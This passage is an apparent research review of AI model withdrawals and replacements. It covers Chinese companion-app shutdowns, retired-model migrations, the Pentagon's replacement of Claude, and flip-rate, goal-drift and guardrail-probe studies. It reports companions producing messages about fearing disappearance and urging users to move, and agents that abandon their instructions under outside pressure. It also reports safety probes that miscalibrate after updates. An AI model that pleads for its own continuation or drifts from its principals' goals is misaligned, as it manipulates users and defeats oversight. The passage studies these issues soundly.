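Three large general-purpose chatbots, Tencent's Yuanbao, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qianwen, withdrew the feature that let users create their own characters. *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight* (Stanciuc, 2026) says the rules forced the companies to do this. *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is more cautious, because the rules did not prescribe one form of withdrawal and several dedicated companion apps stayed open with new restrictions.

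Yuan and colleagues studied 89 posts on the Chinese social network RedNote and more than 3,400 comments and replies. Some users kept their old accounts, hoping their companions would return, and some said goodbye. Others copied chat histories and character descriptions to another app, or tried to rebuild the companion with a model they controlled more directly. The researchers selected the posts for variety, so the study does not show which response was most common.

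In its notice, Doubao referred people who wanted to create new characters to Maoxiang, a companion app also owned by ByteDance. Some users called those who moved there traitors, and some wanted to pressure ByteDance by leaving negative reviews of Maoxiang. Maoxiang's users objected that the reviews would hurt creators and relationships that had nothing to do with Doubao's decision.

The Chinese rules covered the services users were likely to move to as well as the ones they left, much like a restriction on a whole class of chemicals. Maoxiang reportedly blocked some interactions for minors and reminded users of the time every two hours, while Xingye, another companion app, limited minors' access at night. Enforcement was reportedly uneven, so it is unclear how well users were protected after they moved.

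### How much distress the disruptions caused

Do and colleagues provide the broadest comparison of these events. They searched app listings and news reports and compiled 30 disruptions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. They sorted these into six types:

| What changed | Events | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An app, character or model disappeared | 11 | Soulmate's closure |
| A new model ran the same companion | 4 | Character.AI's PipSqueak 2 model |
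| A feature disappeared | 1 | Replika's erotic role-play |
| Users could interact less or keep less of their history | 7 | Character.AI's bar on under-18s |
| The range of permitted conversation narrowed | 5 | ChatGPT's routing of sensitive conversations to different models |
| Users lost one way to reach the companion | 2 | The removal of SpicyChat's iPhone app |

Safety concerns or outside rules were a reason for half of the 30 disruptions. The researchers also rated each disruption on four risks: whether it removed something that sustained the relationship, directly affected a vulnerable group, came without adequate warning, or left users without practical help from the company with the transition.

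The researchers had enough Reddit data to measure the reaction to 19 of the events. They collected about 7.1 million posts and comments from forums about the affected platforms, from 90 days before each disruption to 14 days after. Software classified each one for signs of anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness and suicidal thoughts. It also scored the language of grief for positivity and emotional intensity.

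The researchers then used an *interrupted time series*, which projects the earlier trend forward and measures how far the later data depart from it. For each day, their model combines:

expected level = usual level + earlier trend + changes in comparison forums + jump at the disruption + change in trend afterwards

The comparison forums, which were about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa, helped account for wider changes in what people were posting. The Bayesian hierarchical model starts with broad prior assumptions and uses the data from all 19 events to improve the estimate for each one.

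After an average disruption, the odds that a post expressed suicidal thoughts rose by 11.5%, compared with 10.1% for anxiety and 5.8% for stress. The language of grief also became more intense. The changes in odds are relative, so if 2% of posts normally expressed suicidal thoughts, an 11.5% rise would bring the share to about 2.2%. The 95% interval for the change in suicidal thoughts also includes a small decrease.

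Disruptions that removed something that sustained the relationship raised the odds of suicidal expression by a further 46%, and of loneliness by a further 35%, compared with other disruptions.

Practical help, such as conversation exports, temporary access to the old model, refunds and mental health resources, was associated with less distress. The companies provided it in only 8 of the 30 events. Where they did not, the odds of loneliness jumped 49% higher than where they did, with a 95% interval of roughly 7% to 108%. The gap then shrank by about 4% a day, which would close it in around ten days.

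The study treats all practical help as equivalent, so it can't show which kind worked. The kind of help affects net risk, because a tool for exporting a companion also makes it easier to move to an unsafe app, while a referral to a counsellor does not.

These results do not establish clinical harm. The software classified forum posts and did not assess patients, and people may have visited the forums because they were upset. Except where users lost access completely, the researchers included only disruptions that had provoked a documented negative reaction, which probably makes the average look worse. Distress also does not prove that a restriction was a mistake, because giving up an unhealthy dependence can be painful.

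The study measured users' distress after a disruption, not the safety of what they switched to, so its results belong under transition harm in the net-risk calculation. A user who calmly moved to a dangerous app would look better in these data than one who protested loudly and then stopped using companion apps.

### How users choose a destination

People who want to keep an AI companion look for a service that can reproduce it. Lee and colleagues' interviewees usually copied records of the relationship and instructions for the companion's behaviour into the new service. One who moved to Grok reported that the companion said the same things as before, "maybe a little less poetic". Others doubted it would still be the same companion.

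The Chinese users judged a rebuilt companion by whether it used shared memories and spoke in a familiar way. Some companions had a complete chat history but never referred to it naturally. Running a model at home gave users more control, but many lacked the necessary equipment and technical skill.

Moderation also influenced where users went. Some of Lee and colleagues' interviewees praised Grok for having fewer restrictions, though they often disliked its "frat-boy" manner. They typically described Claude as nice and understanding but less spontaneous than GPT-4o. The praise for Grok, along with the Reddit recommendations that Chang and colleagues found, suggests that restrictions can push some users towards less restricted services.

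Looser moderation is worrying, but it does not always make an app more dangerous. An app that allows erotic conversation between an adult and a chatbot could still respond better to a suicidal user than a stricter app would. The risk is clearer for teenagers, because sexual content is one of the harms that age restrictions are meant to prevent.

The old chatbot's output can also influence the decision. Many interviewees said their companions had encouraged them to move, and some companions had produced messages about being afraid of disappearing. Lee and colleagues think this probably motivated users to act. Users can choose a service for any of these reasons without finding out how safe it is.

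### When employers ban a chatbot

An employer can block a chatbot on its own network, but staff may still be able to use it on their phones or through personal accounts. The Italian ban offers indirect evidence of how workers might respond.

Kreitmeir and Raschky tracked more than 8,000 people in Italy, France and Austria who used GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Among Italian users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing software fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban, but recovered later that week. The researchers think programmers lost time looking for ways round the block and then found them.

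The published standard error is compatible with a fall of anywhere from about 10% to 90%. Three broader measures of activity showed no significant change. The recovery could also mean that programmers had switched to Copilot or managed without AI. A government imposed the ban, so getting around it did not necessarily break an employer's rules.

Surveys that ask employees whether they use unapproved AI can't show on their own whether a ban caused that use, because some employees may have used the same tools before any ban. A better study would compare workplaces before and after a ban with similar workplaces that had none. Figures from companies that sell software for detecting unapproved AI deserve particular caution, since high numbers help them sell it.

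If staff move to personal accounts, they may be using the same model with the same faults, but the employer loses its records of what they ask and any contractual limits on what the supplier does with the data. A fall in chatbot use on the company's network would then look like lower risk, when the risk had only become harder to measure.

### Was the destination safer?

Safety ratings of companion apps are the closest thing to a measurement of harm on the services users moved to. Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) rated Character.AI, Replika, Nomi and other companion apps "Unacceptable" for minors. Testers easily obtained sexual conversations and dangerous advice, including suggestions that users harm themselves or others.

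On these ratings, a teenager who left Character.AI for Replika or Nomi moved from one app rated unacceptable to another, which suggests a shared failure. Because all three apps received the same rating, it can't show which is worse. The tests also took place months before Character.AI barred under-18s, and they measured what the apps could produce for testers, not how often teenagers came to harm.

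A social media expert quoted by the BBC warned that teenagers might move to less safe alternatives. Some could do so without making the bar a regrettable substitution. If 30% of the teenagers who lose access move to other apps and the rest come to no further harm, total harm falls unless the new apps are more than about 3.3 times as dangerous per user. This is the same calculation as for OxyContin users who moved to heroin. The threshold would be lower if some of the teenagers who stop are harmed by losing a source of comfort.

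Nobody appears to have measured what share of users moved to other apps or how dangerous those apps were compared with the old ones. Researchers could recruit teenagers before a restriction begins and regularly ask them which apps they use, how they are feeling and whether a chatbot has given them harmful advice. The researchers would need to keep following teenagers who stop using AI companions, because that group is the most likely to disappear from app data and online forums.

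## How organisations replace AI models in practice

Organisations usually leave better records than individual users when they change AI models. Developers log each change to their code, and a government department may have to defend its choice in court. These records can show which model replaced the old one and how long the change took, but seldom how much harm either model did.

### When a maker retires a model

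The broadest evidence comes from open-source software. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched GitHub for changes in which developers switched away from a model that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had officially retired. Requests to a retired model fail after its shutdown date.

Kim found 22,555 such changes, called commits, in 17,703 projects from 2024 to 2026. Software matched 5,139 of them to an official model retirement, and 3,933 of those concerned models that had already been shut down. Two people read a sample of 300 matched commits and agreed that only 62% were genuine migrations. Many of the others only updated a list of models. Kim used these judgements to correct the main estimates.

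An estimated 82% of migrations came after the shutdown date. The median migration came 39 days after the shutdown and 158 days after the maker announced it. The readers classed 40% of genuine migrations after a shutdown as repairs to a working product, 45% as planned changes that mentioned no breakage, and 14% as tidying up. The share of applications that broke may be lower than 82%, because some may have been idle and some developers may have stopped using the model earlier without cleaning up their code.

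In about 8% of genuine migrations, the application's output had hidden its failure. For example, one program meant to identify dog breeds returned "Golden Retriever" every time. This counts as transition harm in the net-risk calculation, and it can be worse than an obvious outage because people may act on the answers.

Anthropic gave the shortest notice, 60 to 114 days, and 89% of migrations from its models came after shutdown. The figures were 66% for OpenAI and 64% for Google. Kim estimates that making the notice period 2.7 times longer reduces the odds of a late migration by about three-quarters. Individual retirements fit this less neatly:

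| Retired model or service | Maker | Days of notice | Share migrating after shutdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Anthropic | 60 | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 62 | 79% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 114 | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | OpenAI | 181 | 59% |
| GPT-4 vision preview | OpenAI | 183 | 97% |
| Assistants API | OpenAI | 365 | 14% |

Anthropic's highest share of late migrations came with its longest notice period, and two OpenAI retirements with almost the same notice had very different results. Much of the evidence that longer notice helps therefore comes from differences between makers and from one service, the Assistants API. Kim points out that leaving that service meant rewriting code, which may have encouraged developers to plan ahead. Longer notice probably helps, but these data don't show by how much.

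### A new name in the code, and few tests

In about 93% of migrations to a new model, developers just changed the model's name in the code, and the median migration touched two files. Applications built around a specially trained version of the old model needed far more work, with a median of 693 added lines of code.

Only 4.5% of commit messages mentioned an evaluation or regression suite, tests that can show whether a change has broken something that used to work. About 11% of migrations added at least one line of testing code. Developers can test a model without mentioning it, so the true share of migrations that were tested is probably higher. But a developer whose application is down has a strong reason to install the first replacement that runs, even though it may respond differently to the same instructions.

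Developers can make models easier to swap by using an *abstraction layer*, software between an application and its models that lets them change the model in one place. Only 3% of the migrations were in projects that already had one. Of those, 70% still happened after the old model was shut down, almost the same share as in other projects.

Kim concludes that a layer makes the migration smaller, although the median migration added 20 lines in projects with a layer and 8 in projects without one. This may be because projects with a layer are more complex. Either way, being able to swap models quickly didn't lead developers to do it on time.

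### Do developers leave a supplier after a breakdown?

Few developers changed supplier when a model was retired. Of the 2,236 commits that named a new model, 8% switched to a different provider. Roughly 70% kept the provider that had retired the old model, usually switching to the successor it recommended. Another 16% added a second provider and kept the first.

Developers changed provider at the same rate, 7%, whether or not they reported that their application had broken. Most of those who reported breakage bought their existing supplier's next model. This counts against the idea that failure drives deployers to rivals, at least when the failure is an outage.

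The result is weaker evidence about how developers replace a model that has given harmful answers. These applications broke because the maker withdrew the model, which taught developers nothing new about whether its answers were safe. Changing the model name to a recommended successor's is also the quickest way to get an application working again.

Developers who migrated before the shutdown changed provider more often (13%) than those who migrated afterwards (7%). Kim treats the two rates as the same. The difference could be due to chance, or developers with more time may be more willing to consider another provider.

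Experience didn't make developers more likely to migrate before a model was shut down. In 85 projects that went through at least two retirements, 73% of migrations came after shutdown, both at the first retirement and at later ones. Fixes came sooner at later retirements, at a median of 22 days after shutdown compared with 45 at the first. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate increase in the share of migrations completed before shutdown.

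These findings come from model retirements in public code. Banks and hospitals may have support contracts, test teams and regulators that most GitHub projects lack. More popular projects were no more likely to migrate early, which is mild evidence that the pattern isn't limited to hobbyists. The search also missed projects that changed models without naming the old one, and projects whose owners abandoned them when the model disappeared. The second omission matters for regrettable substitution because it leaves out people who chose to have no system at all.

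If so few customers leave, a maker loses little by giving short notice. Departing customers therefore seem unlikely to push makers to improve how they handle routine retirements. Most of these developers switch to the same company's successor, so the most useful safety comparison for them would be between that model and the old one.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US Defense Department's replacement of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, is an example of a much larger deployer changing suppliers under a deadline. US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and it was the first model the Pentagon brought into its classified networks. It also ran inside the Maven Smart System platform, which the data company Palantir makes and the military uses for intelligence analysis and targeting.

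The cause was a contract dispute, not a malfunction. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but refused to permit lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

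Anthropic argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. It also said that AI made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law did not address. A government official quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* said that the two prohibited categories had large grey areas, and that the military couldn't negotiate each use with a supplier or risk Claude unexpectedly blocking one.

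On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments that relied on it six months to phase it out. On 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a *supply-chain risk*, a label that excludes a supplier from sensitive military systems. Two days later a department memo set a 180-day deadline for removing Anthropic's products. Shortly before the ban, Hegseth had told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", and had not called it unsafe.

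The department later added a technical reason. In a memo, Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The court found no evidence that it could. Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the department's systems. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than other "black box" models, so the main difference was trust in the supplier.

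Two courts reached opposite conclusions about the government's actions. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, although the department remained free to choose another supplier. Anthropic was also fighting another designation under a different statute (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic by two votes to one, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority considered the designation reasonable and took seriously the possibility of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". These rulings were about the government's powers and don't establish whether Claude or its replacements make fewer mistakes.

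### What the Pentagon's trial measured

The department began testing rival models at the start of March, three days after Hegseth announced the designation. The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026) describes a trial with 25 people from five military commands around the world, all of whom were already heavy users of the department's AI tools. They tried models from companies including OpenAI and Google on a platform separate from Maven.

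A senior official said the trial would show which models these users preferred and which best supported military operations. The models gave different responses to the same prompts, and adapting the prompts to each model improved the results. The official said users had resisted the alternatives less than expected, but declined to give any scores or rankings.

The official did not describe any measure of harmful errors or safety. "Supporting military operations" could include accuracy, and the official did say the department wanted to avoid wrong targeting decisions. Without the scoring rules, nobody outside the department can tell whether a fast model that sometimes invented a fact would have scored higher than a slower, more accurate one.

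The trial was also too small to detect rare failures. If each of the 25 users had tried 100 varied tasks on a model and seen no serious error, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its failure rate at about 120 per 100,000 tasks. Heavy users are a sensible choice for finding practical problems, but they probably check answers more skilfully than new recruits.

Safety testing may have happened outside the trial of users' preferences. The US District Court for the Northern District of California says the department and cloud providers test each new Claude model before anyone uses it operationally. They give it realistic prompts and compare its responses with those of earlier models and humans. Replacements also had to pass security reviews. But the department has apparently not published results that would let readers compare Claude's failures with those of its replacements.

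### How long the replacement took

Estimates of how long the Pentagon would need to replace Claude varied widely because people were describing different parts of the job. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* cites a source close to Palantir who said that swapping the model itself was simple. In March, Pentagon officials expected the replacement to take more than a month, according to heise's *Pentagon begins replacing Anthropic, OpenAI AI services ready*.

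Contractors were less optimistic. One told Air Force Times that recertifying systems that ran on Claude could take months. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, said certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Palantir would also have to rebuild parts of Maven, because developers had used Anthropic's coding tool to create many of Maven's prompts and workflows.

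OpenAI announced a deal with the department for classified networks within hours of the blacklisting. On 1 May the department signed agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). At the end of August it added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to GenAI.mil, its general AI portal, where Google's Gemini was already available (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

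On 10 September, about a week after the 180-day deadline, Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that Maven had switched "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The department had stopped using Claude by early October, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean news report that cites the BBC. The change took about seven months, slightly longer than the government had planned but much less than the most pessimistic estimate.

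Even then, the military may not have stopped using the flagged system entirely. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, could still use Anthropic's products despite the ban. Senior NSA officials argued that finding and fixing weaknesses in the Pentagon's systems would be far harder without Anthropic's Mythos model.

### What staff did in the meantime

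Some staff replaced Claude with manual work. An official told Air Force Times that people were using Microsoft Excel for some searches of large datasets that Claude had previously handled. Others were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still building automated workflows with Claude, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to wait in case the government and Anthropic settled.

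Delaying a replacement can be reasonable for a deployer that expects to return to its old supplier, because it avoids paying for two transitions. But it leaves less time to test the replacement if the two sides never settle. Contractors had the same dilemma over whether to move fully to a rival or make a change that was easy to undo. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* quotes an investor as saying that ten of their firm's start-ups were already replacing Claude for defence work.

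Staff also lost the benefit of knowing which of Claude's answers to check twice, which they had learned over months of use. Lauren Kahn, a researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that she worried about a slightly higher risk of automation bias early in the transition, because staff might look for Claude's typical mistakes while the new model made others. Her forecast is plausible, but no one has published a count of such errors.

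### Did the replacement lower risk?

Reports about the quality of the new models conflict. Michael told reporters in September that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models, and that they found Grok much faster than both. Earlier in the year, a contractor told Air Force Times that Claude was the best and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Michael was defending a decision he had helped to make, while some contractors stood to lose work they had built around Claude. The models had also changed between the two accounts.

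Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours of work on government systems. The official was comparing whole applications, and the government portal couldn't run the official's own agents or connect to an email inbox, so the difference doesn't show that the portal's models were worse.

The two sides also wanted to reduce different risks. The department worried that a supplier's restrictions might stop a system from working during an operation, while Anthropic worried about how the military might use a working system. Under the net-risk formula, the replacement could fail less often per task and still do more harm if its contract permits dangerous tasks that the old contract prohibited, because exposure to those tasks would rise.

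It is unclear how much that exposure changed. Kahn said the department was using Claude more like a chatbot, with no connection to weapons. Anthropic's restrictions were contractual, and it had no technical means of enforcing them on the department's systems. OpenAI first accepted the department's terms, then added limits on surveillance after a backlash. The new agreements may therefore have changed what the military is allowed to do with AI later more than how it used AI in 2026.

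Having several suppliers is a benefit of the switch. Michael said that depending on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, since any supplier can fall behind. But each model in a mixed system needs its own tests and handles fewer tasks than a single model would, so rare failures take longer to show up. The European chemicals rules have a similar weakness when several substitutes split one chemical's market.

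### The June 2026 suspension

The Pentagon had months to replace Claude, but customers of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lost access suddenly after the government's June 2026 order. They could presumably fall back on an older Claude model, switch suppliers, do the work themselves or wait.

IT Brew's coverage gives advice but no usage figures, so it can't show how many organisations chose each option. Victor Wieczorek, a security executive, said the shutdown had prompted more companies to plan for disruptions. Another executive, Joanna Chen, recommended that companies keep data in isolated environments and know which data goes to each supplier. That would limit one kind of transition harm, in which staff hurriedly give confidential material to a service nobody has vetted.

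Researchers could use Kim's method to study the suspension. If developers replaced the names Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in public code that month, the commits would show what they switched to, and later commits would show whether they switched back. A temporary suspension is especially useful to study because customers who stay with the replacement after access returns have chosen it, whereas customers of a retired model can't go back.

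### Replacing a system because it failed

None of these switches began because a model had given harmful answers. The Pentagon lawsuit does include a smaller failure, which led to a repair. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to make the model suitable for the agency's work. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence in the record that the CDC was unhappy with the result.

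The government's lawyers nevertheless cited the incident repeatedly when defending the ban. A deployer that later wants to drop a model for other reasons can justify the decision by citing an old failure that has been fixed, which makes it even harder to tell from public statements why organisations switch.

Arkansas replaced its failed system with trained human assessors, and hospitals could replace Epic's first sepsis model with its second. To find out whether such a replacement does better, researchers need error counts for the old system and its replacement on comparable work. A hospital could run its old and new sepsis alerts on the same past patients and count the cases each one missed, because it knows who developed sepsis. A police force that changes its face-recognition supplier would find this harder. It may discover a false match after arresting the wrong person, but it often won't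 learn that the system overlooked the right one.

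## Tests of what changes when one model is swapped for another

A hospital that runs its old and new sepsis alerts on the same past patients can find out which alert misses fewer cases and which patients the old alert caught but the new one would miss. An average score doesn't identify these patients, and staff who trusted the old alert have no reason to expect the new errors.

### Negative flips

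A *negative flip* is a case that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong, and a *positive flip* is the reverse. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) defines the *negative flip rate* as the number of negative flips divided by the number of cases the old model got right.

Suppose a deployer tries both models on the same 1,000 cases:

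| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old model right | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Old model wrong | 65 | 35 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The score rises from 900 to 920 out of 1,000, but 45 of the 900 cases that used to work now fail, a negative flip rate of 5%. More than half of the new model's 80 errors are new to the deployer.

A *paired comparison* uses only the 65 gains and 45 losses, because the 890 cases on which the models are both right or both wrong don't help show which is better. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 7% of the time, so the evidence for an improvement is moderate. Another new model might also score 920 by gaining 25 cases and losing 5. A split that uneven would occur by chance about once in 3,000 tests, and the swap would break only 0.6% of the cases the old model got right.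 The second candidate is therefore a much safer choice, even though both have the same average score.

The deployer should also read the 45 lost cases to judge how much damage the new errors would do. With 65 gains and 45 losses, the switch raises total harm if the average new error does more than about 1.4 times as much damage as the average error it removes. That could easily happen if staff have stopped checking the kinds of case that the old model always got right.

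Some flips come from randomness in the models' answers. Running the old model twice on the same cases shows how many flips to expect without any update.

### Flip rates in recent updates

In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) measured flips in a grading task. Each model rated from 0 to 3 how well a passage answered a search query, and the researchers compared its ratings with human ones. They kept the instructions fixed and changed only the model.

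| Update | Correct grades lost, as a share of all grades | Approximate negative flip rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | 2.3% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5 Flash Lite | 5.7% | 11% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 6.7% | 29% |
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | 28.0% | 48% |

The figures in the middle column match the change in accuracy only if they are shares of all grades, although the paper describes them as shares of the grades the old model got right. With the Llama update, 6.7% of all grades went from right to wrong and 21.8% went from wrong to right, and the difference of 15.1 points equals the rise in accuracy. Dividing the middle column by the old model's accuracy gives the right-hand column.

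Gemini Flash Lite and Llama both became more accurate overall while getting some ratings wrong that they had previously got right. However, a rating counted as wrong if it was one grade away from the human grade, and few models matched the human grade more than 60% of the time, so many of these changes were probably borderline cases.

The losses also depended heavily on the instructions. When Yu and colleagues had the models grade passages against a detailed list of questions, the share of grades lost in the GPT update fell from 28.0% to 11.5%. For the update from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash, the same list raised the loss from 4.8% to 11.5%. A deployer therefore can't rely on a flip rate that someone else measured in a different application.

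If people knew in advance which answers an update would change, they could check those answers. Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs of such changes in five updates to small open-weight models, using multiple-choice questions, maths problems and coding tasks. In one case, the old model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal, but the new model chose the howler monkey.

They first predicted flips from the new model's confidence in its answer, then checked whether adding another signal improved the prediction. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler maths. On harder maths and code, comparing the probabilities the two models gave to the same answer helped more often. No signal was best on every task, and combining several rarely beat the best single one.

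Sheng and Lu suggest sending risky cases back to the old model, which works only until that model is retired. Most of the signals also require internal data that makers of hosted models don't provide.

Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) ran a much smaller test by hand in *Test Before You Deploy*. They gave 25 coding prompts to seven Claude models through the ordinary web interface, three to five times each. Login and database code stayed fairly stable, but output that had to follow a strict format often changed. One model wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and another wrapped its output in unrequested data.

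The study gives examples of such breakages but no failure rates, so it doesn't show how often they happen. A database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one test the next, and the researchers think the maker may have changed the model without announcing it. Chance is an equally good explanation, because the same prompt sometimes led to a pass on one run and a failure on another.

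### Inheriting the old model's history

An agent that works on a long project keeps a record of what it has done. When a deployer replaces the model inside it, the new model usually reads that record and continues the work. *New Model, Old Habits* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested how the record affects the new model.

The researchers used series of linked tasks in online shopping, travel planning and web search. A shopping agent, for example, had to buy products compatible with its earlier purchases and stay within a budget. One model did the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the tasks, and a second model did the rest with the full record of the first model's reasoning and actions. The researchers compared the second model's success rate on the remaining tasks with its success rate on the same tasks when it had done the earlier ones itself.

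Models generally did better after inheriting a stronger model's history and worse after inheriting a weaker one's. The change in the new model's score when it inherited the history had a correlation of 0.93 with how much better the old model was than the new one. The correlation was still 0.91 in runs where both histories had the same successes and failures, so earlier mistakes don't fully explain the effect.

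The figure of 0.93 probably overstates the relationship. Both differences subtract the new model's score, so random error in that score shifts them in the same direction. The figure also comes from only 18 combinations of models and tasks.

Choi and colleagues separately examined habits, which the correlation does not measure. Working alone, the larger of two Qwen models mentioned its budget and checked its work more often than the smaller one. After reading the smaller model's history, the larger model did both almost as rarely as the smaller one.

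Replacing the history with a summary made the new model's behaviour less like the old one's. Whether this helped depended on which model was stronger:

| Old model to new model | Remaining tasks completed with full history | With a summary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small Qwen to large Qwen | 23.7% | 29.9% |
| Small Qwen to DeepSeek | 38.6% | 43.8% |
| Large Qwen to small Qwen | 28.6% | 14.7% |
| DeepSeek to small Qwen | 28.2% | 16.9% |

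Even with a summary, the stronger models did worse than when they handled the whole series themselves. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) found a similar loss within single tasks. A stronger model that continued a weaker one's work closed less than half of the quality gap between them, and did better without the weaker model's history.

Choi and colleagues tested only open-weight models, because the leading hosted ones hide their raw reasoning. They also gave each model the whole record, but many agents look up only the parts they need. The study can't prove that the copied habits caused the changes in performance, and it measured task success rather than harm.

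Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, come closer to measuring a safety fault. Their agents managed a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximise profit, while a stream of messages pressed them to favour low-emission companies. GPT-4o-mini gradually abandoned its instructions, while newer models followed theirs for all 30 rounds when they worked alone.

The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash usually moved even further from the original goal. Across all tests of this kind, only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently. All the takeovers in this experiment continued the same GPT-4o-mini run. A second simulation, set in an emergency room, suggested that the size of the effect depends heavily on the setting.

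A replacement can therefore pass every test from a fresh start and still reproduce the flagged system's fault once it starts working from the old records. The two models then share a failure, even though they had nothing in common before the switch. Users who copied an AI companion's chat history into a new app may have carried over some of the old companion's habits in the same way.

A deployer should test the replacement with the history it will receive. Passing on a summary of the facts instead of the full history seems sensible when the old system was at fault, although it can reduce performance if the old model was more capable. Nobody appears to have tested whether a summary removes a safety fault.

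### Prompts, filters and fine-tuning

Deployers often refine a prompt for months to suit one model. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tested prompts tuned for one model on others. The prompts improved the new model's accuracy in 31 of 49 pairings and reduced it in 16. In a language-reasoning test, *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found that prompts tuned for another model lowered accuracy by an average of 1.4%. Reusing an old prompt rarely causes a severe loss of accuracy, but it can cause some, so the deployer has to test it on the new model.

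Some safety filters depend on the model more directly. A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity and flags a prompt when its score passes a threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the underlying model without changing the probes. The false alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons, and in the worst it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In one comparison it fell by at least half, so the filter became more permissive than the deployer intended.

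The probes still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost as well as before, so a standard accuracy check would not have detected the problem. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought false alarms back to about 1% in all nine comparisons in the study's first phase. The reset takes little effort if the deployer knows it is necessary.

*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) reports that small changes to a model's internal activity reduced toxicity filters to near-random guessing, while the filters remained highly confident. The changes were simulated, and the real updates in Shire and Kim's study did far less damage. A filter that reads only text avoids this problem, but it may still treat the new model's answers differently because of their style.

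*Fine-tuning* is extra training that adapts a model to a particular job, often by adding a small set of weights called an *adapter*. According to *Cross-LoRA* (2025), deployers usually have to retrain or discard an adapter when they replace the model, and many no longer have the original training data. *ReLoRA* (2026) tried old adapters on updated versions of the same model and found that they worked less well than before but better than no adapter. If fine-tuning taught a model to pass certain requests to a human, a replacement without that fine-tuning may answer those requests itself.

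### What users know about the old model

Some experimental evidence supports Lauren Kahn's concern that Pentagon staff would look for Claude's typical mistakes and miss those of its replacement. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) used an online game to study the effect of updating an AI. Players decided whether to accept the AI's verdict on a product or work out the answer themselves, a method that was always accurate but earned nothing. The AI was right 80% of the time and made its errors on a recognisable type of product, such as blue squares.

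Halfway through, an update raised the AI's accuracy to 85%. When the update only removed errors, players earned more. When it also introduced errors on new types of product, they earned less than players whose AI had not changed, because they trusted it when it was wrong.

The study's *compatibility score* is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right. It equals one minus the negative flip rate, so the flip rate also indicates how much of users' experience with the old model no longer applies.

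*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) points out that performance recovers as people learn the new system's weaknesses. Until then, a doctor who gets different diagnoses for two identical patients before and after the update can't assume the newer diagnosis is right. Recovery may be slow. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse.

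### A published migration procedure

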